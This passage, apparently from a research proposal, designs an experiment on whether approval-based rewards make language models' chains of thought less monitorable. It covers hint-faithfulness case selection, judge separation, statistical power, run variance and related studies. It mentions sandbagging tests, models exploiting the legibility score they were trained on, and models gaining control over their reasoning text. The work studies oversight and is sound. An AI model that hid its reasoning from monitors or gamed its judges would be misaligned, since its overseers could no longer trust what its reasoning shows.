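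Chance can make a hint seem influential when it isn't. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this produced a false alarm at OpenAI. Late in one training run, a test for deliberate underperformance seemed to show monitorability falling. By then, the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, and many of the cases the monitor seemed to miss were ordinary mistakes. The same false alarm could occur in the verifiable arm, where the model learns to ignore hints.

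They select cases with one set of samples and measure monitorability with another, so that the selection doesn't inflate the estimate. They take 30 samples with the hint and 30 without, use 18 of each for selection, and keep a case only if the difference exceeds 1.96 times its estimated standard error. For example, if the model recommends the expensive grinder in 9 of 18 attempts without the hint, it would have to do so in at least 15 of 18 with the hint for the conversation to count. They then measure monitorability on the remaining 12 samples of each kind.

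### Keeping the judges apart

The people or models that judge legibility shouldn't be the ones that supplied the satisfaction reward, or persuasive writing could raise both scores. The judges also shouldn't know which arm of the experiment an answer came from.

The fourth arm also needs different judges for training and evaluation, because its model may have learned to exploit the legibility score it trained on. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) used one judge for training and three different monitors for evaluation. Anwar and colleagues similarly kept an independent judge to audit one of their tasks, but in one comparison they also made its verdicts part of the reward, so those verdicts can't serve as an independent check on that run.

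### How many cases, and how many runs?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in faithful reports from 60% to 55%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of independent cases they need in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45] / (0.60 − 0.55)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The bracketed term is the sum of the two variances, 0.4875, so n is about 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or 1,530. Detecting a two-point fall, from 60% to 58%, would require about 9,500 cases per arm. If the researchers compare the satisfaction arm with each of the other three and split the 5% risk equally among the comparisons, they need about 2,040 cases per arm for the five-point fall.

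A conversation counts only if the hint changed the recommendation. If the hint does so in a fifth of conversations, getting 1,530 cases requires 7,650 conversations. Ten rewordings of one conversation are not ten independent cases.

This calculation treats each arm as a single fixed model, but two runs with the same reward can produce different models. Suppose the true rate of faithful reports varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. With one run per arm, the difference between two arms would then have a standard deviation of 5.7 points by chance alone, more than the fall the researchers are looking for. No number of prompts can fix this. Including variation between runs, the approximate number needed per arm is

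runs = 2 × 7.85 × (0.04² + 0.24 / m) / 0.05²,

where m is the number of cases tested in each run.

| Cases per run | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 150 | 20 |
| 1,530 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

With 1,530 cases per run, the experiment would need about 44 runs across the four arms. An unlimited number of cases would reduce that by only one run per arm. The actual number of runs needed is slightly higher because the researchers have to estimate the spread from a small number of runs.

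The assumed spread of 4 points between runs may be too low. In Yan and Hewitt's coding task, one model's monitorability averaged 0.27 over three runs, with a spread of 0.27, because its reasoning shrank in some runs to phrases such as "Output code". If the rate of faithful reports varied that much, detecting a five-point fall would take about 460 runs per arm.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found similarly wide variation in accuracy with random rewards. In one experiment, a model's accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. When comparing models, they kept the answers, rewards and starting adapter weights the same. Using the same prompt order and random seeds across the four arms could likewise remove some of the noise.

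To draw a conclusion about language models in general, the experiment would also need several starting models. Laubrock made 18 comparisons, but they came from only six model families. A test that based its degrees of freedom on all 18 comparisons gave a p-value of 0.003, while one that treated each family as one unit gave 0.012.

### The closest published studies

No published study appears to include all four arms. This table shows how near several of them come:

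| Study | Human approval | Shuffled or random | Verifiable | Legibility term | Looks inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and Hewitt | No | No | Yes, correct and flawed | No | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | One probe test |
| Mao and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Xiong and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Attention |
| Anwar and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes, without approval | No |

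Yan and Hewitt provide the cleanest comparison of two rewards, with the same starting model and prompts in both arms. They also tried describing the reward to the model during training, which is a kind of repair arm, but this made the monitor raise more false alarms about correctly trained models. They trained until the reward converged and did not match the arms on KL divergence.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of models trained with random, format-only or incorrect rewards. It looks for circuits that retrieve memorised answers, so it doesn't show whether the activations became harder to read. Fitting probes to the same models could provide data for the shuffled arm with little extra work.

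### What outsiders can test, and what they can't

Anyone with a modest computing budget can already do part of this experiment, because OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus are open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Ravulapalli and Chadha used only public models and a single machine with eight GPUs. In OLMo 2, the accuracy of their probe rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference training and reinforcement learning. Laubrock also found that most of the changes in the models' answers happened during supervised fine-tuning. Both results suggest starting the four arms from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Neither result isolates the effect of approval, because each stage also changes the data and builds on the one before.

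Outsiders can make the measurements with the public part of OpenAI's monitorability suite, which includes Guan and colleagues' method for selecting cases but not the tests that rely on private or restricted data. OpenAI's CoT-Control is also open source and would show whether the model in any arm gains control over its reasoning text.

Outsiders could also train the four arms. Yan and Hewitt trained models with up to 120 billion parameters through a commercial service, using small add-ons to the weights. Outsiders would probably have to get the satisfaction reward from paid raters or an existing reward model, but either is enough to test the mechanism at that scale.

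Only the developers of the largest closed models have the activations, the full chains of thought, the checkpoints saved during training and the ratings of millions of real users. They could branch a production training run just before adding users' ratings to the reward, then train one branch on the real ratings and another on shuffled ones. They could also ask buyers months later whether they were still happy with their purchase, and train a third branch with those answers as the satisfaction reward.
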